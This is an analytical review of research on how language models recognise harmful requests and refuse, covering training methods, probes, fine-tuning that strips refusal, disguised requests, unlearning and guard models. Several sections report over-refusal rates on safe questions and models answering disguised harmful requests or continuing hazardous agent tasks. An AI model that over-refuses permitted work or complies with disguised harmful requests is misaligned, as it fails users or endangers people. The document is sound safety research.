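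One reply is that recent base models have seen much text written by or for chatbots. Qwen2's developers report adding instruction data and synthetic text from earlier Qwen models to its pretraining data, and critics suspect that Qwen 1.5's data were similar. Ordinary web text collected since the release of ChatGPT also contains chatbot refusals. A base model trained on such text could learn to refuse by imitation before any safety training.

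LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests even though its training data predate ChatGPT, so chatbot text in the training data can't fully explain why base models refuse. However, its refusals were often short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations of its chat version. Steering it towards refusal often made it claim that it did not understand or was unable to help, and removing the refusal direction did not stop it refusing. Pythia 12B, an older base model with public training data, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt presented them as a conversation with an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, although many of these refusals were claims of inability.

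A base model may refuse simply because a refusal is a plausible continuation of text in which an assistant receives a harmful request. Pretraining would then supply both the wording of refusals and some idea of when people refuse. Refusing for this reason wouldn't require the dedicated refusal direction that OLMo acquires later.

The steering results for Qwen and Gemma are also compatible with the weak precursor in OLMo. The 2024 directions came from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so they probably mix $H$ with $R$. Adding such a direction to a base model could raise its estimate of harm and make a refusal the likely continuation, even if the base model has nothing like the chat model's refusal direction. LLaMA 1 looks more like OLMo, which suggests that pretraining's contribution varies with the model and its data.

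### Three ways to train refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second added written reasoning before the reply to explain why a request is safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that trains the model to favour a better reply over a worse one.

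The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe questions that each model refused and the percentage of harmful requests, plain and disguised, that it answered.

| Training | Llama: safe refused | Llama: harmful answered | Gemma: safe refused | Gemma: harmful answered | Qwen: safe refused | Qwen: harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0 | 65.5 | 0.4 | 72.1 | 17.2 | 33.3 |
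| Supervised | 59.6 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 62.4 | 7.4 |
| With reasoning | 42.8 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 24.0 | 4.3 |
| ORPO | 34.4 | 1.2 | 31.6 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning without reasoning produced a poor match between harm and refusal. Gemma, for example, refused 36% of the safe questions and answered 31% of the harmful requests. When reasoning was added to the training examples, the same base model refused fewer than 1% of the safe questions and answered about 8% of the harmful requests. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the information needed for the better match must have been in the base model already or come from the reasoning examples.

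These two methods can be compared more reliably with each other than with ORPO, which used different prompts because it needs pairs of replies. Nguyen and colleagues counted refusals of safe questions by matching stock phrases, which can miss refusals worded differently. In a repeat run of one Gemma model, 7% of harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

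Nguyen and colleagues then compared the internal directions associated with refusal. Each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three models, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from training with reasoning. The direction's length, relative to the average activation, peaked in the middle layers of Llama and Qwen after supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually across the layers after training with reasoning.

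The components involved in refusal also differed between training methods. In Llama, an attention head had the largest effect on refusal after supervised fine-tuning, while an MLP had the largest effect after training with reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, as well as the data, shapes how a model computes refusal.

That conclusion covers both harm recognition and refusal, because their direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. A method could therefore have changed how the model represents harm, how it decides to refuse, or both. They also suggest that harm concepts come from pretraining, since patching affected refusal even at the first layer. But activations there contain little beyond the words themselves, so patching them could affect refusal just by changing the wording that later layers receive.

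### What remains after training removes refusal

If recognition and refusal are separate, later training might remove one and leave the other. Zhao and colleagues found that after they trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm-belief score at the instruction-final token was almost unchanged. This held for every amount of training they tried, and on requests outside the training data. Latent Guard, which uses this score, would therefore still flag the requests.

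Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the refusal representation, which weakens this result as evidence for separation. If both scores stayed nearly the same while the models stopped refusing, the training did not selectively remove the refusal signal at the end of the prompt. It may have acted on a later stage, as the compliant persona did in Zhong and Li's experiments. Averaging the score over all layers could also hide a large change in a few of them. Either way, a refusal signal at the end of the prompt did not guarantee a refusal.

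Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found that harm information similarly persists in models used for writing code. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, three models complied with about 97 to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests in one benchmark. But probes on their late layers separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

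These probes used the last token of the prompt. In an ordinary chat model, a harm probe at that position could succeed by detecting refusal. That is less likely here because the models rarely refused, although a refusal signal could persist without being used, as it apparently did in Zhao and colleagues' models. The probes could also have relied on the wording of the requests. Tian and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the high AUC shows only that some direction separates the requests. It does not show that the model still uses that direction or that it is the same one as before.

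In fact, the harmfulness direction had turned by an average of 54.4 degrees across five models. If later layers continue to read harm along the old direction $\hat v_{\text{old}}$, the part of the new signal that reaches them is

$$\hat v_{\text{old}} \cdot v_{\text{new}} = \lVert v_{\text{new}} \rVert \cos 54.4^\circ \approx 0.58\, \lVert v_{\text{new}} \rVert .$$

A signal of the same length would register only 58% as strongly in those layers, while a newly trained probe could still read it accurately. Harmful fine-tuning might therefore weaken the connection between recognition and refusal without erasing the information about harm. But later layers could have adapted to the new direction, and Tian and colleagues don't test whether the change in direction caused the loss of refusal.

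The evidence from individual neurons is harder to interpret. Of the neurons selected for their association with harm in the original models, 44 to 55% were less active after harmful fine-tuning. About half would be less active if each neuron were equally likely to change in either direction.

A model may still recognize harm after training on harmful examples because nothing in that training discourages recognition, rather than because it understands harm deeply. The training rewards compliance, and a model can comply while still distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A fairer test of how durable recognition is would train a model to treat the two kinds of request as equivalent, then examine what happened to both the harmfulness and refusal signals.

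### Preserving refusal during later fine-tuning

Tian and colleagues also developed SAFEHOLD, a method for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. It adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} .$$

Both extra terms use the same eight harmful prompts, which the company chooses in advance. The first penalises changes in the probabilities that the original model gave to every possible first word of its reply. If $q_i(v)$ is the original probability of word $v$ after prompt $i$, and $p_i(v)$ the current one, the penalty is

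$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first token}} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sum_v p_i(v) \log \frac{p_i(v)}{q_i(v)} .$$

The second term trains the model to produce a complete refusal, because Tian and colleagues had found that models often began to refuse and then complied. In one fine-tuned model, 32 requests had at least a 90% chance of getting a reply that opened with a refusal, but 22 of those replies went on to harmful content. Such a model's decision to refuse can evidently still change after the first few words.

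Across five models fine-tuned on harmful data, SAFEHOLD reduced compliance with harmful coding requests from 95.1% to 23.1%. Compliance was 71.9% with the first-token term alone and 43.3% with the refusal term alone. With both terms, but the refusal term limited to the refusal's first word, compliance was 61.7%, so most of the reduction depended on training the rest of the refusal.

The original models had complied with 52.0% of these requests, so SAFEHOLD strengthened refusal as well as preserving it. Over-refusal on XSTest was 2.7%, down from 4.3%. Refusals trained on only eight prompts therefore extended to hundreds of other harmful requests but not to safe questions with alarming words. We would expect this if the models already had a general harm signal that training could link to refusal. However, the coding requests and XSTest questions also differ in subject and form, so the models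 may not have distinguished them by harm alone.

Neither extra term refers to the harmfulness direction, but with SAFEHOLD that direction turned by only 20.4 degrees on average, so protecting refusal also limited changes to the representation of harm. The simplest explanation is that the extra terms generally keep the model closer to its original state. Still, the result shows that the representations of harmfulness and refusal can change together during training even if their directions are nearly perpendicular.

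The benefit depends heavily on the settings. Halving the weight on the refusal term raised average compliance to about 49%, and doubling the weight raised it to about 38%. Tian and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for their main result, so their chosen setting may look better than it would on new data.

### Training the harm and refusal signals together

HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, acts on the internal signals directly. It measures how closely the activation at the instruction-final token aligns with the harmfulness direction, and how closely the activation at the prompt-final token aligns with the refusal direction:

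$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{instruction-final}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{refusal}} = \cos(h_{\text{prompt-final}}, v_{\text{refusal}}) .$$

On harmful prompts, the training loss penalises either value for falling below a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{refusal}}) .$$

On harmless prompts, it penalises either value when it rises above zero. Other loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. HARC applies the loss at a few layers where the two directions are well separated, mostly late in the network, and recalculates the directions as the model changes.

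It also applies a similar loss to the first 32 tokens of the reply, where Chua and colleagues found a harm signal even for some requests that had not produced one at the end of the prompt. Their directions for the reply avoid the usual mixture of $H$ and $R$. The harm direction comes from comparing harmful and harmless replies, none of which are refusals, and the refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful replies to the same requests. Late in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, as they are in the prompt. The signal in the reply could come partly from its harmful vocabulary, so it doesn't show that the model had understood the request all along.

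The table compares HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The harmful requests are disguised to get past the model's training, and general ability is the average score on five benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests answered (%) | XSTest safe questions refused (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
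| Llama 3.1 8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Supervised | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models refuse more requests of every kind, whereas HARC made refusal more selective. On a second test of over-refusal, the rate fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen and rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama. Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's advantage to pairing harm with refusal. But unlike plain supervised fine-tuning, HARC also includes the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original, and that term alone could prevent some over-refusal.

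HARC's loss adds separate penalties for the harm and refusal signals, and the pressure to raise one is the same whatever the value of the other. A model could therefore satisfy the loss with two independent mechanisms that respond to the same training prompts, without refusal depending on harm recognition. After training, the cosine between the two directions rose in the treated layers and those that follow, but a cosine can't show whether one signal causes the other. Strengthening only the harm signal, and checking whether refusal rises more in the trained model than it did before HARC training, would show whether HARC had created a dependence.

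One group of disguised requests provides indirect evidence about that dependence. These requests produced almost no harm signal at the end of the prompt, and HARC reduced compliance with them only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC strengthens existing recognition but cannot create it. However, the requests also produced almost no refusal signal, so the result doesn't show which of the two signals HARC needs.

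The harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular in late layers, but HARC shows that a modest amount of training can bring them closer together without reducing general ability. Later training on harmful data can undo this, which Chua and colleagues attribute to how little of the model HARC changes.

### Safety judgements in pretraining text

A connection learned during pretraining might last longer. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, tested this by inserting short safety judgements into the pretraining text. They divided each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. Unsafe labels also included the kind of harm and came before a marker that ends the text. The model therefore learned to judge what it had just read or written and to stop if it judged the text unsafe. Post-training used the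 same format, with a judgement of the user's request at the start of each reply.

In this design, the model states whether text is safe and stops if it judges the text unsafe, so it can fail either by judging unsafe text to be safe or by omitting the judgement. Li and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to make these judgements in both pretraining and post-training with one trained to make them only in post-training. When given disguised or manipulated harmful requests, the model trained this way in both stages made fewer incorrect judgements and rarely omitted the judgement.

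It also identified 91.2% of unsafe replies in a classification test, compared with 80.4% for post-training alone. Its precision, the share of flagged replies that were unsafe, was 94.9%, down from 97.8%. That works out to about 4.9 false alarms for every 100 unsafe replies in the test, up from 1.8. Pretraining therefore improved detection but also increased mistakes on safe text, which could lead to over-refusal if the model makes the same mistakes on users' requests.

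Li and colleagues also built an artificial world of medicines and their effects. Asking which medicine causes heart failure counts as harmful there, but asking what a medicine does is acceptable, even if the answer is heart failure. A small model with safety judgements stayed fairly resistant to attempts to elicit harmful answers, which succeeded 7.6% of the time at inference and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It answered 75.0% of the safe questions correctly. Filtering the harmful examples out of pretraining was much less effective. The rule for harm is far simpler than in reality, but the experiment avoids the usual confusion between a dangerous subject and a harmful request.

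In the larger model, the connection between recognising harm and refusing lasted through later fine-tuning only when the developer could add a few safety examples to the customer's data and prompt the model to begin its reply with a judgement. With these measures, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, it complied with 20.8% and 79.5%. Later fine-tuning could therefore weaken even a habit practised throughout pretraining. Training at several stages can strengthen the connection between recognition and refusal, but none of these methods has made it resistant to unrestricted later training.

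## Whether recognising harm requires general world knowledge

Base models already contain much of the information that harm probes detect, and some of it presumably comes from learning about the world in general. It is tempting to conclude that a model can't recognise harm without such learning, or that nobody could remove the recognition without damaging the rest of the model. That conclusion runs together four claims:

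1. Present models use world knowledge to recognise harm.
2. A detector can catch obvious cases without world knowledge.
3. No detector can catch hard cases without it.
4. Nobody can remove harm recognition from a model without reducing its general ability.

Models may use world knowledge to recognise harm without needing it. For example, a model could draw on broad knowledge of chemistry to spot a hazard that a short list of dangerous mixtures would also cover. If hard cases do require world knowledge, then evidence that current models catch some of them would show that those models use it.

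The claims about obvious and hard cases are compatible, but the claim about hard cases is true by definition if "hard" only means that a detector without world knowledge can't recognise the harm. It is more useful to call a harmful request hard if some harmless request has nearly the same wording and only someone who knows the subject can tell them apart.

The claim about removal doesn't follow from the claim about hard cases, because the dependence runs the other way. If recognition needs knowledge, then

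$$\text{recognition} \Rightarrow \text{knowledge},$$

so taking away the knowledge takes away the recognition. This leaves room for a model that keeps its knowledge and has no recognition. The claim about removal rules that model out, since it amounts to

$$\text{general ability} \Rightarrow \text{recognition}.$$

Getting from one to the other requires a further premise, for example that any model will work out the harm anyway if it knows an action's consequences and can reason about them.

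### Two prompts

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates over-refusal with the question "How do I kill a Python process?", which is harmless despite the word "kill". The question "Can I clean a closed bathroom with bleach and then an ammonia cleaner?" has no alarming word, and recognising the danger requires knowing how the two products react.

| | Python process | Closed bathroom |
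|---|---|---|
| Alarming word | "Kill" | None |
| Fact that settles the matter | In computing, to kill a process is to stop a program | Bleach and ammonia react to give off a toxic gas |
| Other relevant facts | None | The first cleaner leaves a residue, and gas builds up in a closed room |
| Likely error of a word-based detector | False alarm | Miss |
| Suitable reply | The answer | A warning |

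The first prompt requires very little knowledge. A detector could handle it with a rule that treats "kill" as harmless near "process", even if it contained no other information about computers. But the rule would be brittle, since "How do I kill a python in my garage?" shares most of the prompt's words and is about a snake.

A rule could also catch the second prompt by flagging any request that mentions both bleach and ammonia. But it would miss a request that says "glass cleaner" instead of "ammonia". Some glass cleaners contain ammonia, so the detector also needs information about ingredients. If the user cleans with bleach and then rinses with plain water, this danger disappears, though the wording hardly changes. Each variation requires another fact, and a detector with general knowledge of household products would already have many of them.

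The bathroom prompt also shows why recognition and refusal need separate tests. The user means no harm and is the person at risk, so a refusal alone would not give them the warning they need. Models may be particularly poor at recognising this sort of danger. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants given a scene from the user's viewpoint, reports that models most often judged requests that endanger the user to be entirely harmless.

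### The case for necessity

The best argument for necessity is that harm depends on consequences, and consequences depend on facts. One can write the expected harm of helping with a request $r$ as

$$H(r) = \sum_c P(c \mid r, F)\, b(c) ,$$

where $c$ ranges over possible consequences, $b(c)$ is how bad each one is, and $F$ stands for the relevant facts about the world. Imagine a world in which bleach and ammonia don't react. The bathroom prompt has the same words there, but its answer is different. Nothing in the wording tells a detector which world it is in, so a detector that reliably gets such cases right in our world must have information about our world.

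I find no good way around this argument as far as it goes.

Needing information to recognise harm does not show that a model relies on its general world knowledge to do so. The information could be narrow, stored outside the model, or held in a part of the model used only for recognising harm.

A small classifier might hold only the relevant facts. For example, 200 cleaning products make 19,900 pairs, and a table with one yes-or-no entry per pair would take about 2.5 kilobytes. It would catch every dangerous pair without any understanding of chemistry. But the same products make 1,313,400 sets of three, and heat, dilution or poor ventilation multiply the number again. Whether a classifier needs general knowledge therefore depends on whether the hard cases are few enough to list. If people keep producing new combinations, a general grasp of how substances behave is a far more compact way to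 cover them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a narrow detector of roughly this kind to find text about biological threats in pretraining data. It first passed the 91.58% of documents that contained too few terms from a list of suspicious words. A small text classifier, fine-tuned on 198,184 documents, could then judge the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. But Llama 3.3 70B had produced the list, and experts had labelled many of the classifier's examples. A detector can be small because a more knowledgeable person or model has already identified what to look for. This detector also only had to identify a subject, which is easier than judging whether a request about that subject would cause harm.

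Another reply is that a detector could look up the facts. This would work for the bathroom prompt if the detector searched for every pair of products a user mentions. A detector that searches only when it flags a possible danger would need some knowledge to flag it, and would also have to interpret the search results.

Even if recognising harm requires general knowledge, it need not share all its representations with other tasks. A model could store what it knows about a chemical reaction once and use it both to answer chemistry questions and to estimate harm. Cutting the connection to the harm estimate would then leave the chemistry knowledge intact. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the general harmful-request features left knowledge of the specific danger in place, which gives this view some support.

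General world knowledge can also be insufficient for recognising harm. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that a model uses what the user supplies to infer whether a request is legitimate. The same laboratory question may be harmless from one person and dangerous from another, and a model can't determine who is asking from its knowledge of biology.

### Models that have the facts and miss the danger

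Wu's team used CB-Bench, a set of 600 requests in 150 groups of four, to test whether models respond to a request's consequences or its wording. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds alarming or mild with a question whose answer is dangerous or harmless, so alarming wording and actual harm vary almost independently. The table gives the errors of some of the 12 models on the two mismatched kinds of request, those with an alarming background and a harmless answer and those with a mild background and a dangerous answer.

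| Model | Dangerous question, mild background: answered (%) | Harmless question, alarming background: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.9 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.1 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, instruct | 20.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.8 | 46.2 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on surface signals and reason weakly about outcomes. Their results include many errors, but also evidence of sensitivity to outcomes. GPT-OSS refused about 83% of the dangerous questions with a mild background and only 46% of the harmless ones with an alarming background. A model that followed wording alone would refuse the harmless ones more often. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so each rate probably leaves out some requests, but the gap is wide.

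The background sentences can also convey what the user intends. If someone says they want to hurt a colleague and then asks an innocent question, caution may be reasonable, and a refusal wouldn't show that the model had reacted only to words. More importantly, CB-Bench scores replies and refusals, not harm recognition, so a model that answers a dangerous question may still have recognised the danger.

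An instruction to consider consequences adds no facts about the request, so it is a useful test of whether models fail to apply what they know. Without any such instruction, Qwen2.5 7B answered 35.3% of a set of plain harmful requests and 65.6% of XSTest's safe questions. A general safety instruction lowered these rates to 7.7% and 45.7%, while an instruction about consequences lowered them to 6.3% and 50.0%. The consequences instruction therefore gave similar protection with slightly less over-refusal, though both instructions made the model refuse more safe questions than before.

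Training on written explanations of consequences worked better than training on ordinary safety explanations. It reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 7B answered in another benchmark from 41.0% to 18.6%, and raised the share of XSTest's safe questions that it answered from 65.6% to 70.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, barely changed (71.8% to 71.5%). Training on ordinary safety explanations gave 22.1% on the harmful requests and 68.4% on the safe questions. However, a much larger model wrote the explanations of consequences, so their quality may account for some of the advantage. The explanations could also have taught the model a few facts.

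A harmless-sounding question paired with a picture of something dangerous is a closer analogue of the bathroom prompt. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro completely failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7% of such cases, and GPT-5.1 in 34.5%. When the researchers rewrote the questions to state a malicious purpose, GPT-5.1's failures fell to 1.5%. The rewritten questions are obvious cases in the sense used here, because a detector can catch them from the stated purpose without predicting the consequences.

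Gemma 3 12B failed in only 2.9% of cases when given a written safety policy for the relevant category of risk. The researchers infer that the failures don't come merely from a lack of reasoning capacity. That seems right, though the policy may have supplied knowledge as well as directing attention to it. A model that has read a policy about hazards might also warn about harmless pictures, so a low failure rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

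*SEAM* (2026) reports a similar gap in agents that operate a computer, when only information on the screen reveals the danger. The agents completed harmful tasks as well as harmless versions of them, which the researchers attribute to a failure to combine knowledge the agents had. Two agents built for computer use went ahead in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases even when a sentence stated the hazard. Missing knowledge can't explain those failures. The agents may not have recognised the hazard, or they may have recognised it and continued because their training rewards finishing the task. *MortalMATH* (2026) found that reasoning models kept solving a maths problem after the user had described a life-threatening emergency, and attributes this partly to what training had reinforced.

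*Safety for Whom?* partly separates the two explanations by scoring whether a model identifies the intended action and the resulting harm. Gemini 3 Flash Preview identified both for 70.7% of requests, yet answered half of them. No open model identified both for more than about half of requests. These scores are based only on what models write, but they suggest that knowledge, recognition and refusal can each fail separately.

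### Less toxic text in pretraining

A more direct test is to change what a model can learn and then measure what it recognises. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) did this for toxic language, such as profanity, insults and threats, in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of documents in C4, a large collection of web pages, and created different versions of the dataset by removing documents based on their scores. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on these versions, then fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and tested it.

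The table includes two of their four tests. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and DynaHate contains examples from several adversarial rounds of data collection. The last column shows the average relative change across all four tests.

| Documents removed | Data left (%) | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Least toxic | 92.2 | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4 |
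| Most toxic, mild filter | 94.9 | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9 |
| Most toxic, strict filter | 60.8 | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2 |

The strict filter also removed nearly 40% of the data, and scores on general question answering fell by 2.7% on average, so some of the loss could come from having less text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic documents improved identification, while a filter that removed slightly fewer documents from the toxic end made it worse. In a separate comparison, a quality filter left only 45.6% of the data and still raised identification by 1.8%.

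The strict filter lowered the ToxiGen score by less than one point and the DynaHate score by 8.6 points. One would expect this difference if fine-tuning on labelled examples is enough for the easier cases, while the harder ones also depend on what a model learned in pretraining. But DynaHate may differ from ToxiGen in other ways too, so the difference is at most weak evidence for this explanation.

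Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much toxic content, up to 25% of the mix. As the share of 4chan text rose, the models became steadily better at identifying toxic statements, while their general ability barely changed. With the total amount of text held equal, MMLU accuracy was 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%.

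Li and colleagues also trained probes on the models' attention heads with 8,960 labelled statements. Adding 25% 4chan text raised the probes' average accuracy by 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95% interval). This average gain is small, but more heads also reached high accuracy, which may matter more.

Exposure to relevant text therefore improved recognition of toxic language without a matching gain in general ability. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so these models had little academic knowledge, and they could still learn something about toxicity. But neither study tested whether models recognise harmful requests. An insult is usually offensive in its wording, whereas the bathroom prompt is dangerous because of what would happen afterwards. The results show that particular kinds of text help a model recognise toxic language, but not how much factual knowledge it needs to foresee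 an injury.

### Removing knowledge of particular hazards

*Deep Ignorance* comes closer to testing factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. When the filtered models couldn't compare answer options, they did no better than chance on questions from the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce their performance outside biology.

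The filtered models would be well suited to testing harm recognition, but O'Brien and colleagues tested only their knowledge and general ability, not whether they could tell a dangerous biological request from a harmless one. Ordinary refusal tests would reveal little because the models weren't trained to follow instructions, but researchers could use a probe to compare the filtered models' activations with those of the unfiltered model.

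One of their experiments bears on whether a model could look facts up instead. They wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the abstract of a relevant paper. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model that never learned a fact in pretraining can therefore use it when someone supplies it, at least to choose an answer. It is still untested whether the model can also use the fact to judge a danger that nobody has mentioned.

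O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep precise knowledge, such as a scientific detail, out of a model because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents. A general tendency, such as producing toxic language, doesn't depend on precise knowledge and is harder to filter out. Recognising harm probably needs some of each. The idea that poisoning someone is bad must appear throughout the training data, but the fact that two particular products make a poison may appear in only a few documents.

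Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations away from a chosen subject. In Zephyr 7B, this lowered accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Specific knowledge can evidently become much less accessible with little loss of general knowledge. However, the WMDP evaluation didn't test harm recognition, and neither did the evaluation in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which combined hazardous-knowledge questions with MMLU.

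*SoSBench* (2025), a benchmark of hazardous requests in six scientific fields, found that unlearning biology and chemistry reduced harmful answers but could also hurt performance on scientific tasks. A reduction in harmful answers is poor evidence about recognition, because a model that has forgotten the subject can't give a harmful answer whether or not it recognises the danger. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) found that some models that read several images at once appeared safe because they hadn't understood the request.

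Unlearning could leave recognition largely intact if recognising harm takes less detailed knowledge than causing it. A model might lose the technical steps for breaking into a hospital's computers and still know that doing so would endanger patients. The two are harder to separate in the bathroom prompt, because knowing that the mixture is dangerous could help someone cause harm or avoid it. Removing all knowledge of toxic gases might make a model less able to protect people from accidents.

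A suitable experiment would compare a full model with one that lacks knowledge of a hazard, on both obvious and hard requests about that hazard. If $A$ is the accuracy with which each model separates harmful requests from closely matched harmless ones, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \bigl(A^{\text{full}}_{\text{hard}} - A^{\text{removed}}_{\text{hard}}\bigr) - \bigl(A^{\text{full}}_{\text{obvious}} - A^{\text{removed}}_{\text{obvious}}\bigr) .$$

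If only hard cases depend on the missing facts, $D$ should be well above zero, and supplying the missing fact in the prompt should restore accuracy. Testing hard requests about an unrelated hazard would show whether the removal had caused wider damage. None of these filtering and unlearning studies reports such a comparison.

### Larger models and small guards

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. This is only weak evidence that recognising harm draws on world knowledge. Larger models generally know more, but they are also better at following instructions and understanding long questions, which can raise their scores too.

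In CB-Bench, larger models in the Gemma 3 family answered more of the dangerous questions and refused fewer of the harmless ones. The Qwen2.5 family showed no steady trend. Since the benchmark doesn't score whether a model recognises harm, the Gemma result might mean that larger models recognise less of the danger, or that they recognise it but refuse less often.

Guard models give a cleaner comparison because they only classify. Two rows of the table give F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a guard flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The other two rows give accuracy.

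| Guard | Smaller version | Larger version | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 77.7 (1B) | 81.1 (8B) | F1 |
| HaloGuard | 90.9 (0.8B) | 92.1 (4B) | F1 |
| ShieldGemma | 62.4 (2B) | 54.7 (9B) | Accuracy |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9 (1B) | 48.4 (8B) | Accuracy |

The GuardReasoner and HaloGuard scores come from the papers that introduced those guards, *GuardReasoner* (2025) and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). The other two pairs come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), so only scores within a row are comparable. *GLiGuard* (2026) also reports that guards don't necessarily improve with size. Its own fast classifier averaged 87.7 on harmful prompts, while the best guard tested, which has 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4.

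Small guards can evidently do well on current benchmarks, which supports the claim about obvious cases but is much weaker evidence about hard ones. If hard cases made up 3% of the harmful prompts, catching all of them rather than none would raise a guard's detection rate by only three percentage points. HaloGuard's larger version caught 1.7 points more than the smaller one, and its developers report that it is more sensitive to harmful intent in ambiguous inputs. The average rates can't show whether knowledge of consequences accounts for that gap.

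Even a guard model with a billion parameters has some world knowledge, because guards such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are fine-tuned from general language models that learned from a great deal of ordinary text. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) has only 12.6 million parameters, and its F1 score on one benchmark was 83.5, compared with 77.3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. But it reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, so it can use information the larger model has already computed about the prompt. Its small size shows that reading a harm signal takes little computation, but doesn't show how much knowledge was needed to produce that signal.

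The word-count classifiers that did so well on familiar collections are better evidence for the claim about obvious cases, because they contain no knowledge beyond their training labels. Testing the claim about hard cases would require training small classifiers without general pretraining and trying them on combinations of facts that their labels didn't cover.

### Removing recognition while keeping general ability

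Whether anyone can remove recognition cheaply depends partly on how much its representation overlaps with others. Li and colleagues measure this with what they call entanglement. For a feature with direction $v_i$ of length 1, it is the largest overlap with any other feature's direction:

$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j| .$$

If an intervention erases the direction $v_i$ from a model's activations, the most similar feature $v_j$ keeps a fraction $1 - E_i^2$ of its squared length. When the entanglement $E_i$ is 0.8, that feature keeps only 36%, so erasing one concept badly damages another, but it keeps 99% when the entanglement is 0.1.

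Li and colleagues found that, in a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as they added more examples of it. If harm behaves the same way, a model that has learned more about harm might represent it more separately, which would make that representation easier to remove without losing anything else. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so the toy model's values don't apply to them, but the direction of the effect might.

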